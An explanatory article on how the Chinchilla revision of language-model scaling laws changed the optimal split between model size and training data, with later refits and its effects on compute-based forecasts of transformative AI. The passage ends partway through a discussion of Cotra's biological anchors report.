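# How the Chinchilla revision of scaling laws changed estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI

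## Training compute, scaling laws and forecasts of transformative AI

Developers of a language model, a program that predicts text, have to divide a limited training budget between the size of the model and the amount of text they train it on. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020), from the AI company OpenAI, proposed a rule for this division. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), from the AI company DeepMind, replaced it with a rule that calls for far more text. The DeepMind researchers tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla, and the revision is now known by that name.

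Forecasters had also used the 2020 results to estimate how much computation it would take to produce AI with an effect on the world like that of the industrial revolution, and from that, when such AI might arrive. The Chinchilla revision changed these estimates, though not all in the same direction. Understanding why requires a few terms from machine learning and a rough idea of how such forecasts work.

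### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text by performing a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs are called parameters, and a model's size is its number of parameters, N. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion parameters. The smallest of the paper's eight main models, GPT-3 Small, has 125 million.

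The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan and colleagues' collection of web pages had about 16 billion words and about 23 billion tokens, or 1.4 tokens per word. The amount of training data, D, is the number of tokens the network processes in training, including repeats. For GPT-3, D was 300 billion. The network went through English Wikipedia 3.4 times and through less than half of the largest source, a filtered crawl of the web.

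At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments). The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, and a model's loss is the average over many positions. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 means that the right token typically got a probability of about 1 in 20, and a loss of 2 means about 1 in 7. A network that spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. Training adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of text, in the direction that lowers the loss.

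No model can reach zero loss, because text is partly unpredictable. Many sentences have several good continuations, and no amount of training can make it certain which one a particular writer chose. The loss due to this unpredictability is the irreducible loss, E. The rest is reducible loss, which more parameters and more data can shrink.

### Why training compute is about 6ND

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that the hardware performs during training. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. (FLOP/s, with the slash, is a speed and not an amount of work. Papers from around 2020 also count in petaFLOP-days. One of these is the work of a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day, which comes to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.)

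For a standard language model, C follows from N and D. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so the run from input to prediction, the forward pass, costs about 2N FLOP. Then comes the backward pass, which determines how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, breaks this pass into two calculations at every layer of the network. One is for the layer's own parameters and the other for the inputs that reach it from the layer before. Each costs about as much as the forward pass did, which adds another 4N. That makes 6N FLOP per token, and over D tokens:

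C ≈ 6 × N × D

For GPT-3, the calculation is 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI's table lists 3.14 × 10^23 because OpenAI used an unrounded parameter count of 174.6 billion.

The formula omits part of the compute used by attention, the operation by which the network relates the tokens of a passage to one another. This part grows with the length of the passage, but for GPT-3 it is only about 1.4 percent of the forward pass, according to a more detailed formula from Kaplan and colleagues. A larger correction applies to mixture-of-experts models, where N must count only the active parameters because only some of the parameters process any one token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Training it on 17 trillion tokens comes to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP,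 and using all 400 billion parameters in the calculation would give a figure about thirty times as high.

The formula 6ND, where D is the amount of training text, also does not cover everything that developers now do to a model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to pretraining, the long first stage on ordinary text. The paper counts reinforcement learning separately because in that later stage the model also generates its own practice answers, which takes only forward passes. But forecasts of transformative AI deal in orders of magnitude, and for a standard model 6ND is easily accurate enough for that.

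### Scaling laws, and the choice that a fixed budget forces

Loss falls with scale in a surprisingly regular way. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to the results of many training runs, that gives the loss as a function of model size, data or compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, defines the basic form as a power law with a floor:

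L(X) = L∞ + k / X^α

Here X is whichever quantity the researcher varies, L∞ is the lower limit of the loss, k is a constant, and the exponent α measures how quickly the loss falls as X increases.

Additional compute usually reduces a model's loss only slightly. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of 11 percent. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, about a million. (Their equation has no floor, and they noted that the curve must flatten eventually.) Such a law lets researchers extrapolate to large models from small ones, which are cheaper to train. Some of the trends in the 2020 paper held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and GPT-3 continued the trend in compute for about two more with only small deviations. But these laws are curves fitted to past results,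 and nothing guarantees that they continue to the scales that interest forecasters. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, since the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another.

More parameters lower the loss, and so do more tokens, but both cost compute. Developers often know their budget in advance, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out: they have a certain number of chips for a certain number of weeks, and they can usually afford to train a very large model only once. With C settled, the product of N and D is settled too, and a developer who wants a model twice as large has to train it on half as much text. GPT-3's budget of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP would have paid for any of these:

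| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 3 trillion | 171 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| 1.75 trillion | 30 billion | 0.017 |

A split can be too lopsided in either direction. If the model is too small for its data, additional text mostly repeats lessons that the network has no room to represent. If the data are too few for the model, many of the parameters stay undertrained. A common formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues used, treats these as two separate shortfalls and adds them to the irreducible loss:

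L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The term with N is the loss due to limited model size, and the term with D is the loss due to limited data. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, E, α and β from training runs. The compute-optimal split is the pair of N and D that minimizes L while keeping 6ND equal to C. The 2020 paper's rule for this split puts most of any increase in compute into a larger model, while the 2022 paper's rule increases model size and data in equal proportion.

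### Transformative AI

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Under his more detailed definition, AI could qualify by doing everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could also qualify by performing, at about the cost of human labour, the jobs that in 2016 made up most full-time employment or more than half of the world's wages, or by being the decisive technology itself, for instance in surveillance or weapons.

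The definition is based on a system's effects and does not specify its internal workings or the breadth of its abilities. That makes it looser than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can. A system that only read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments could count as transformative if it sped up science enough.

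Forecasters cannot directly convert an effect on history into a number of FLOP, so they choose a more concrete proxy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) considered the training of one "transformative model". According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, many copies of this model, running at once, would have to change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. For its own 2023 forecast, Epoch AI's leading candidate was the ability to produce scientific work that readers cannot tell from the real thing. The choice of proxy is a matter of judgment, and a good deal of the disagreement between forecasts comes from this choice, which is made before any scaling law is applied.

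### How a compute-based forecast works

Forecasters use compute partly for convenience, because it can be measured in a standard unit and its past growth is recorded. Epoch AI calculates that the compute used to train AI models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more and partly because hardware improved. The first model in Epoch AI's dataset to exceed 10^26 FLOP, more than 300 times the compute of GPT-3, was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Another reason to use compute is that a lack of it seems to have held the field back. Researchers had proposed many of the methods behind deep learning decades before machines became fast enough to make those methods competitive.

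Compute may not be the main limit on progress at every later stage. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, Karnofsky warns that the method assumes compute is the bottleneck. Developers also need researchers, experiments and a way to give a model an enormous number of tries at the task that matters. If one of these proves harder to obtain than compute, the forecast date will be too early.

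Given the assumption, the forecaster must estimate two quantities. The first is the compute requirement, which is the number of FLOP needed to train transformative AI with the algorithms of a stated year (2020 in Cotra's report and 2023 in Epoch AI's model). The second is the compute that a developer could use in each future year. Epoch AI starts from the largest training run of 2023, which it estimated cost $61 million at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The forecaster then projects how spending will grow and how compute prices will fall.

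Better algorithms reach the same performance with less compute. Forecasters account for this by using effective compute, which is the actual number of FLOP multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year. If algorithms become ten times as efficient after a base year of 2023, a training run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 10^27. The forecast year is the first in which effective compute exceeds the requirement. Since every input is uncertain, Epoch AI draws a value for each from a range, calculates the forecast year, and repeats this many times. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 is the share of draws in which effective compute exceeds the requirement by that year.

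Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI requires 10^30 FLOP, and that effective compute starts at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and grows tenfold each year. Effective compute would reach the requirement after 4.6 years, and a requirement ten times higher would add one year. Recent growth has been close to this rate. Compute has grown 4.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 2.5-fold (Epoch AI's starting figure, which comes from computer vision), which together make 11-fold. Cotra assumed slower growth after 2025, with spending doubling every two years, the price of compute halving about every two and a half, and algorithmic efficiency doubling every two to three. At those rates effective compute grows tenfold in about two and a half years, so a tenfold error in the requirement would move her date by that long. The shift would be larger once spending neared its ceiling, which she set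 at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP.

Forecasters use scaling laws mainly to estimate how much compute transformative AI would require, and they have done this in two ways. In a fixed-size forecast, the forecaster sets the number of parameters and then estimates how much data they need. Cotra did this, deriving her parameter count from a comparison with the human brain. In a fixed-performance forecast, such as Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", the forecaster sets a level of performance and then looks for the training run that reaches it with the least compute. Whether the 2022 revision raises or lowers the compute requirement depends on whether the forecaster fixes size or performance.

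## The 2020 scaling law and its 2022 revision

### The Kaplan rule

Kaplan and colleagues derived their rule from small transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and most later language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and were trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Most runs made 250,000 parameter updates, each on a batch of 2^19 tokens (about half a million), for a total of 131 billion tokens. The researchers excluded embeddings, the numbers that represent each vocabulary token inside the network, from their parameter counts because the trends looked cleaner without them, a choice that later turned out to matter.

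For each amount of compute, they looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss. The best size grew quickly with compute, and the best amount of data grew slowly:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

(The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponents must add up to 1 because C is 6ND.) Under this Kaplan rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 10^0.73 = 5.4 times as large on 10^0.27 = 1.9 times as much text. Almost all of the extra text goes into larger batches, because the best number of updates grows only as C^0.03.

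The rule was based on experiments in which large models learned more from each token than small models did, and so reached any given loss after fewer tokens. It therefore seemed best to train a very large model and stop early, when its loss was still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach. The researchers concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

Developers followed the general advice. Between 2020 and early 2022 they built larger and larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and only 270 billion tokens. Taken literally, the Kaplan rule recommended going further still. Its fitted constant is 1.3 billion parameters for a budget of one petaFLOP-day, which for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP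 works out at 480 to 800 billion parameters. (The lower figure allows for the batch size that Kaplan and colleagues recommended, which doubles the compute in exchange for a faster run.)

### The data needed to avoid overfitting

The 2020 paper contains a second relation between model size and data, and this is the one that forecasters took up. It concerns overfitting, which happens when a network trains on too little text and fits the peculiarities of that text instead of patterns that carry over to new text. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of various sizes on subsets of their data, some as small as about 20 million tokens, and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text no longer fell. They then compared the result with what the same model achieved on the full dataset. The penalty for having too little text depended on the ratio of N^0.74 to D, and to keep it within 0.02, roughly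 the difference between two runs with different random seeds, a developer needs

D ≳ 5,000 × N^0.74

For a model with a billion parameters, this gives 23 billion tokens, about the size of the whole dataset. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, it gives about a trillion tokens, more than three times what OpenAI used.

This overfitting relation gives the amount of text needed to train a model until it stops improving, while the Kaplan rule gives the amount to use when compute is the only limit, in which case training stops much earlier. Under the Kaplan rule, data grows only as N^0.37, where N is model size. A model 100 times as large would need 5.5 times as much data under the Kaplan rule and 30 times as much under the overfitting relation. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the overfitting relation does not usually describe compute-efficient training.

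"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also notes that its rule for allocating compute eventually conflicts with its findings on overfitting. If model size grows as C^0.73, data must grow as C^0.54 to avoid overfitting, which is twice the exponent the rule allows. Past some scale, a developer who follows the rule will therefore have too little text to avoid overfitting, even without repeating any of it. The paper estimates that this happens at around 10,000 petaFLOP-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and predicts that its scaling laws will break down at or before that point. It described the point as many orders of magnitude away, but Gopher was trained with two-thirds of that compute.

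### The Chinchilla rule

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the exercise at a larger scale. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models in their analysis had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of those in the 2020 paper had fewer than 100 million. They then estimated the best split in three ways:

- **Training curves.** They trained each model size four times, for different lengths of time, and recorded how the loss fell. At 1,500 levels of compute, they noted which run had the lowest loss at that point, and fitted a power law to the sizes of the winners.
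- **Equal budgets.** They fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and spent each one on models of many sizes. Plotted against model size, the final losses for one budget form a valley, and the bottom of the valley is the best size for that budget.
- **A formula.** They fitted the equation L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses of all the runs and calculated the best split from it.

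| Method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan rule | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The optimal model size and amount of data grow with compute at about the same rate under all three methods. The equal-budget method gave similar results on two other datasets, with size exponents of 0.50 on web text and 0.53 on computer code. If both quantities grow as the square root of compute, their ratio stays constant. The training curves give a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is known as the Chinchilla rule. A model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on 20 billion tokens, and one with 1 trillion parameters on 21 trillion.

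With ten times the compute, the Chinchilla rule recommends a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much data. The difference from the Kaplan rule looks modest over one factor of ten, but it compounds. It is also much larger for someone who starts from a model size and asks what training will cost:

| | Kaplan rule | Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compute × 10: model size | × 5.4 | × 3.2 |
| Compute × 10: data | × 1.9 | × 3.2 |
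| Compute × 10,000: model size | × 830 | × 100 |
| Compute × 10,000: data | × 12 | × 100 |
| Model size × 100: data | × 5.5 | × 100 |
| Model size × 100: compute | × 550 | × 10,000 |

### Deriving the split from the loss formula

The formula shows why the best split takes this form. With a fixed budget, D equals C/(6N), so a larger model shrinks the size term, A/N^α, and raises the data term, B/D^β. The best model size is the one at which a slight increase in N would lower the size term by exactly as much as it raised the data term. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero gives the condition

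α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

If α and β are about equal, the model-size and data terms of the loss should be about equal too. A developer who finds that most of the reducible loss comes from the data term has made the model too large for the compute budget.

Substituting C/(6N) for D and solving for N gives the compute-optimal split:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

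The exponents in the Chinchilla rule therefore depend only on α and β. When the two are equal, both exponents are one half, and the number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. When β is smaller than α, the data term falls more slowly than the size term as its input grows, so the number of tokens per parameter has to rise with compute. A small error in α or β has little effect near the budgets at which researchers measured the losses, but a large effect on an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude.

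### Gopher against Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the rule at the compute budget DeepMind had already used to train Gopher. Their three methods estimated that the best model for that budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters, at most a quarter of Gopher's size. They chose the upper end and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, Gopher took 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP and Chinchilla 5.9 × 10^23, which the researchers treat as equal.

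Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every task. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 percent correctly, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher, 43.9 percent for GPT-3 and 25 percent for random guessing. Forecasters had expected the best model of June 2023 to reach 63.4 percent. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, it averaged 65.1 percent, compared with Gopher's 54.4 percent. Chinchilla also cost much less to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

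The comparison has some weaknesses as a test of the rule because it rests on one pair of models, which differed in more than size and data. Chinchilla used an improved version of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. Its training text was also four times as long, so it was more likely to include some test material. For this reason, Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on their pure text-prediction results than on MMLU. They also ran a smaller, cleaner experiment at 10^21 FLOP, in which they used the same settings to train the model size that the Kaplan rule recommended (4.7 billion parameters) and the size that their own training curves recommended (2.8 billion). The smaller model reached a lower loss.

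Under the Chinchilla rule, a model of Gopher's size (280 billion parameters) is compute-optimal only at a budget of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, 17.2 times Gopher's. (This budget corresponds to 5.9 trillion training tokens, the figure in the Chinchilla paper's table. The paper's text gives 6.8 trillion.) Under the Kaplan rule, the same model would be compute-optimal at 1.4 to 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of what DeepMind used to train it. The revision therefore raised the compute-optimal budget for a model of this size by a factor of between 36 and 73, even though it also showed how to train a better model with the same compute.

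### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of a run and then let it decay, because small steps at the end allow the model to settle at a lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used a decay timed for 130 billion tokens in every run. After 10 billion tokens, for example, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned for 10 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a badly timed decay raises the loss, but not that it changes the exponents.

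Two papers from June 2024 tested this and found that learning-rate decay explained little of the gap. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of it to leaving embeddings out of the parameter count. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model but make up most of a very small one. By a formula that Pearce and Song fitted to the Chinchilla paper's list of models, a network with a billion other parameters has about 47 million in its embeddings, under 5 percent of the total, while a network with a million other parameters has 4.7 million, or 83 percent.

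Pearce and Song then rewrote the Chinchilla loss formula to leave out embeddings, and used it to simulate training runs for 20 models in the size range of the 2020 paper. A power law fitted to these simulated runs had a size exponent of 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the constants of the 2024 refit. So if the Chinchilla formula were true, someone who studied small models and left out the embeddings would still have arrived at something close to the Kaplan rule. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from Kaplan's learning-rate scheme to Hoffmann's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann's explanation implies that it should have fallen.

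Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took a more laborious route. They reproduced the 2020 result on two datasets with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, and then changed the procedure one step at a time. In over 900 training runs, the size exponent fell from about 0.85 to about 0.50:

| Procedure | Exponent, RefinedWeb data | Exponent, OpenWebText2 data |
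|---|---|---|
| As in the 2020 paper | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It needs one parameter for each combination of vocabulary entry and internal dimension, and Kaplan and colleagues left these parameters out of both model size and compute. Across the 16 models of Porian and colleagues, size grows 174-fold with the last layer counted and about 2,500-fold without it. The omission inflates the apparent growth in compute by the same factor. But compute spans about twice as many orders of magnitude as model size, so its growth is distorted proportionally less, and the exponent relating model size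 to compute comes out too high.

The warmup in the 2020 recipe lasted 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model, which was more than the best amount of training data for the smallest models. These models had to get through the warmup before they could perform well, so they appeared to need more tokens than they really did. As compute grew and models trained well past the warmup, the best number of tokens therefore hardly seemed to increase, and nearly all the extra compute seemed to belong in model size. The batches were also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred updates at half a million tokens each. Once the researchers had chosen the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size, they reproduced the Chinchilla rule without decaying the learning rate. Their prediction of the best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget was within 15 percent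 of Chinchilla's actual size.

Both papers therefore reject the decay explanation and point to the same missing parameters. (Kaplan's models appear to have used the same table for the embeddings and the last layer.) They disagree about how much this omission explains. Pearce and Song attribute nearly the whole gap to it, while Porian and colleagues attribute less than half.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting point. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.88, then corrected it to 0.73 to account for their fixed batch size. Pearce and Song tried to explain the corrected figure, while Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected one and so had more to explain. This difference doesn't fully account for the disagreement, because Porian and colleagues also reproduced the corrected figure. With tuned batch sizes but Kaplan's warmup and parameter count, they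 got 0.72, which suggests that warmup still played a part.

Porian and colleagues have the stronger evidence on this point. Their experiments used about as much compute as Kaplan's, and roughly a thousand times more than Pearce and Song's. Pearce and Song's simulation also applies the Chinchilla formula to models with as few as 790 parameters, although the smallest model used to fit that formula had 44 million. Pearce and Song describe the two papers as complementary and say they identified the main cause, not the only one.

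For forecasts, how much each cause contributed matters less than the fact that all three have smaller effects at larger scales. The last layer becomes negligible as models grow, any fixed warmup eventually becomes short relative to the run, and large models are less sensitive to badly chosen settings. The Kaplan exponent therefore describes small models measured in a particular way, and there is no reason to extend it to very large ones.

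### The 2024 refit

The Chinchilla paper's own estimates of the best model size were inconsistent. For Gopher's compute budget, its formula gave 40 billion parameters, while the training curves gave 67 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to a slight curvature in the data, which affected the formula more than the other methods. They built Chinchilla close to the size given by the training curves, but many later calculations used the formula's constants.

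In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a paper from Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the formula fit the data poorly. They did not have the original measurements, so they reconstructed them from a figure in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, in which each dot's position gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. This yielded 245 runs, of which they excluded five with extremely little data per parameter. The published formula's predictions for these runs were systematically off. Its error ranges were also far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues had put the size exponent between 0.454 and 0.455, a precision that would have required about 600,000 training runs.

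There were two causes. One was rounding. The paper printed β as 0.28, while a comment in its source file had 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens that difference changes the data term by about 13 percent. The other was an error in the fitting. The program that searched for the best constants used the average error over all runs where it should have used the sum. The average was such a small number that the program stopped before it had reached the best values. Hoffmann and colleagues have confirmed this. Letting the search finish gives quite different constants:

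| Constant | 2022 paper (unrounded) | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| E (irreducible loss) | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Size exponent, β/(α+β) | 0.46 | 0.51 |

The large change in B is less dramatic than it looks, because the higher β offsets most of it. What matters is the data term as a whole. At Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.142 with the old constants and 0.075 with the new ones. The size term barely changes (0.085 and 0.081). With the old constants, then, Chinchilla was short of data, and the formula called for a smaller model and more text. With the new constants the two shortfalls are nearly equal, as the condition for the best split requires when α and β are close. The refit assigns Chinchilla's budget a model of 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per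 parameter. The old constants give 41 billion parameters and 59 tokens per parameter. (Besiroglu and colleagues put the two ratios at about 20 and about 70.)

The same calculation shows that Gopher was trained on too little data. With the refit constants, its size term is 0.050 and its data term 0.132, so the lack of data accounts for nearly three-quarters of its reducible loss of 0.182. Chinchilla's reducible loss is lower, at 0.157.

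Since α and β are now almost equal, the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters also stays almost constant as compute grows. At 10^30 FLOP, the refit gives an optimum of about 13 tokens per parameter, compared with about 200 under the old constants, so the refit matters for any forecast that takes its compute requirement from the formula. The reducible loss of the best model also falls slightly faster than before, as C^-0.178 instead of C^-0.155, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. Kaplan and colleagues had found a much slower decline, but for the total loss, including its irreducible part. Pearce and Song show that most of the gap comes from this difference, together with Kaplan and colleagues' use of small models and their exclusion of embedding parameters.

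### How firm the ratio is

So far, the equal growth of model size and data has held up better in later studies than the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper do not match the model designs listed beside them. The standard way of counting gives totals 4 to 15 percent lower. When they refitted the formula with three different sets of counts, the best ratio stayed near 20 each time, falling by at most about one token per parameter for every tenfold increase in compute.

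They also deliberately distorted the parameter counts to see which errors would overturn the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the ratio but leaves it constant across compute budgets. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model is worse, because it affects small models most and makes the ratio rise or fall with compute. Leaving out the embeddings is roughly an error of this kind. The tests are reassuring about the parameter counts, but they reuse the 2022 experiments, so they can't show whether other models and datasets would behave differently.

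Other data partly answer that question. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that the best model size grows as the square root of compute in both the Chinchilla experiments and the separate Farseer runs. The paper argues that α and β are both one third in general, close to the refit's 0.35 and 0.37. If so, the best number of tokens per parameter is (B/A)^3, and a 10 percent error in B/A changes it by about a third. A and B can also vary with the text and the design of the network. The result therefore supports the square root but suggests that the figure of 20 tokens per parameter is specific to particular experiments.

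Data quality seems to have some effect too. Porian and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek found a size exponent of 0.58 on one dataset and attributed it to cleaner text, which would favour larger models. Porian's group got 0.52 on the same dataset and suspects that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text. They also report that Hu and colleagues found a best ratio well above 20 tokens per parameter.

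Some of the recent criticism concerns methods. Czech and colleagues, in a 2026 paper cited by *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), report systematic biases in the curves fitted under the equal-budget method. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that a formula fitted only to runs with one ratio of tokens to parameters is unreliable for other ratios. In its tests, the Chinchilla formula fitted this way explained 78 percent of the variation in loss on average, and Kaplan's formula 50 percent. Hoffmann and colleagues varied the ratio widely, so the problem mainly concerns researchers who would update the constants using runs with only one ratio.

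The Chinchilla formula itself may also need to change. It treats the effects of limited model size and limited data as separate, whereas Kaplan's equation for overfitting let them interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two approaches. On the full set of Farseer runs, its formula had about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error when predicting the loss of models larger than those used for the fit. In the test that extrapolated farthest, the two formulas had nearly equal errors.

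*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still recommends the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter to developers who want the lowest loss for a given training budget, though many developers use more tokens to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The overview also lists exponents of about 0.45 and 0.55, which match the faulty fit from 2022 and would move the ratio away from 20 as training compute grows.

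The ratio of tokens to parameters is probably right to within a factor of two or so at the budgets where researchers have measured it, for models and text like those in the 2022 experiments. It is less certain at the larger budgets that interest forecasters. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that their fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP and above. An error of 0.018 in the size exponent, which is their standard error, would by itself change the ratio by a factor of two between 10^21 FLOP, where the measurements are, and 10^30 FLOP. Over the same range, replacing the Kaplan exponents with the Chinchilla exponents changes the amount of training data by a factor of more than 100.

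## A forecast made before the revision: Cotra's biological anchors report (2020)

Cotra dated her report July 2020, so she had to rely on Kaplan and colleagues' results to estimate how much training data a transformative model would need. She combined them with estimates of the computation brains perform, hence the term "biological anchors". In the post releasing the draft, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described her numbers as "very much in flux".

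The report has six anchors, each a different way of reaching a compute requirement. Three of them, the neural network anchors, carry most of the weight and share one formula:

Training compute = F × H × K × N^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, and N is its number of parameters. K × N^α is the number of data points it needs, and H is the length of each data point in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words per second, so for a language model it is the time needed for three or four words, however fast the hardware runs. (The formula has no separate factor for the backward pass, but a factor of three hardly matters here.)

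### From the brain to a parameter count

Cotra started with the human brain's computation, relying on Joseph Carlsmith's report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith's most plausible range runs from about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, and Cotra took 10^15 as her central value. She then multiplied it by ten because she thought the network designs of 2020 were probably less efficient than brains. One of her reasons was a comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who found that human technologies typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. This gives F a median of 10^16 FLOP per subjective second.

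Cotra then estimated the model's parameter count from F, the FLOP per second needed to run it. In typical networks, each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP per forward pass. Cotra expected a transformative model to need between 0.1 and 10 forward passes per second, since people speak about 2.5 words per second and react to events in about a quarter of a second. Together these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model that runs on 10^16 FLOP per second would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She thought the lower parameter counts somewhat more likely, because developers would try to limit parameters to reduce the amount of data needed. For simplicity she divided F by about 30, which gives a median of 3 × 10^14 parameters. That is slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

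Because this is a fixed-size forecast, it accounts for performance only by assuming that a network of this size would be transformative if given enough suitable training.

### The data relation

A worked example in the report shows the data relation with numbers in it. Cotra estimates the cost of training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do, and gives the number of data points as

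1,700 × N^0.8

She assumes a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and a running cost of 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. Each data point is an hour of play. The total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices, and she suggests that this cost explains why nobody had built such a model. (The report prints 10^11 in place of N, which would make the total about 4 × 10^26. The stated result follows from 3 × 10^9.)

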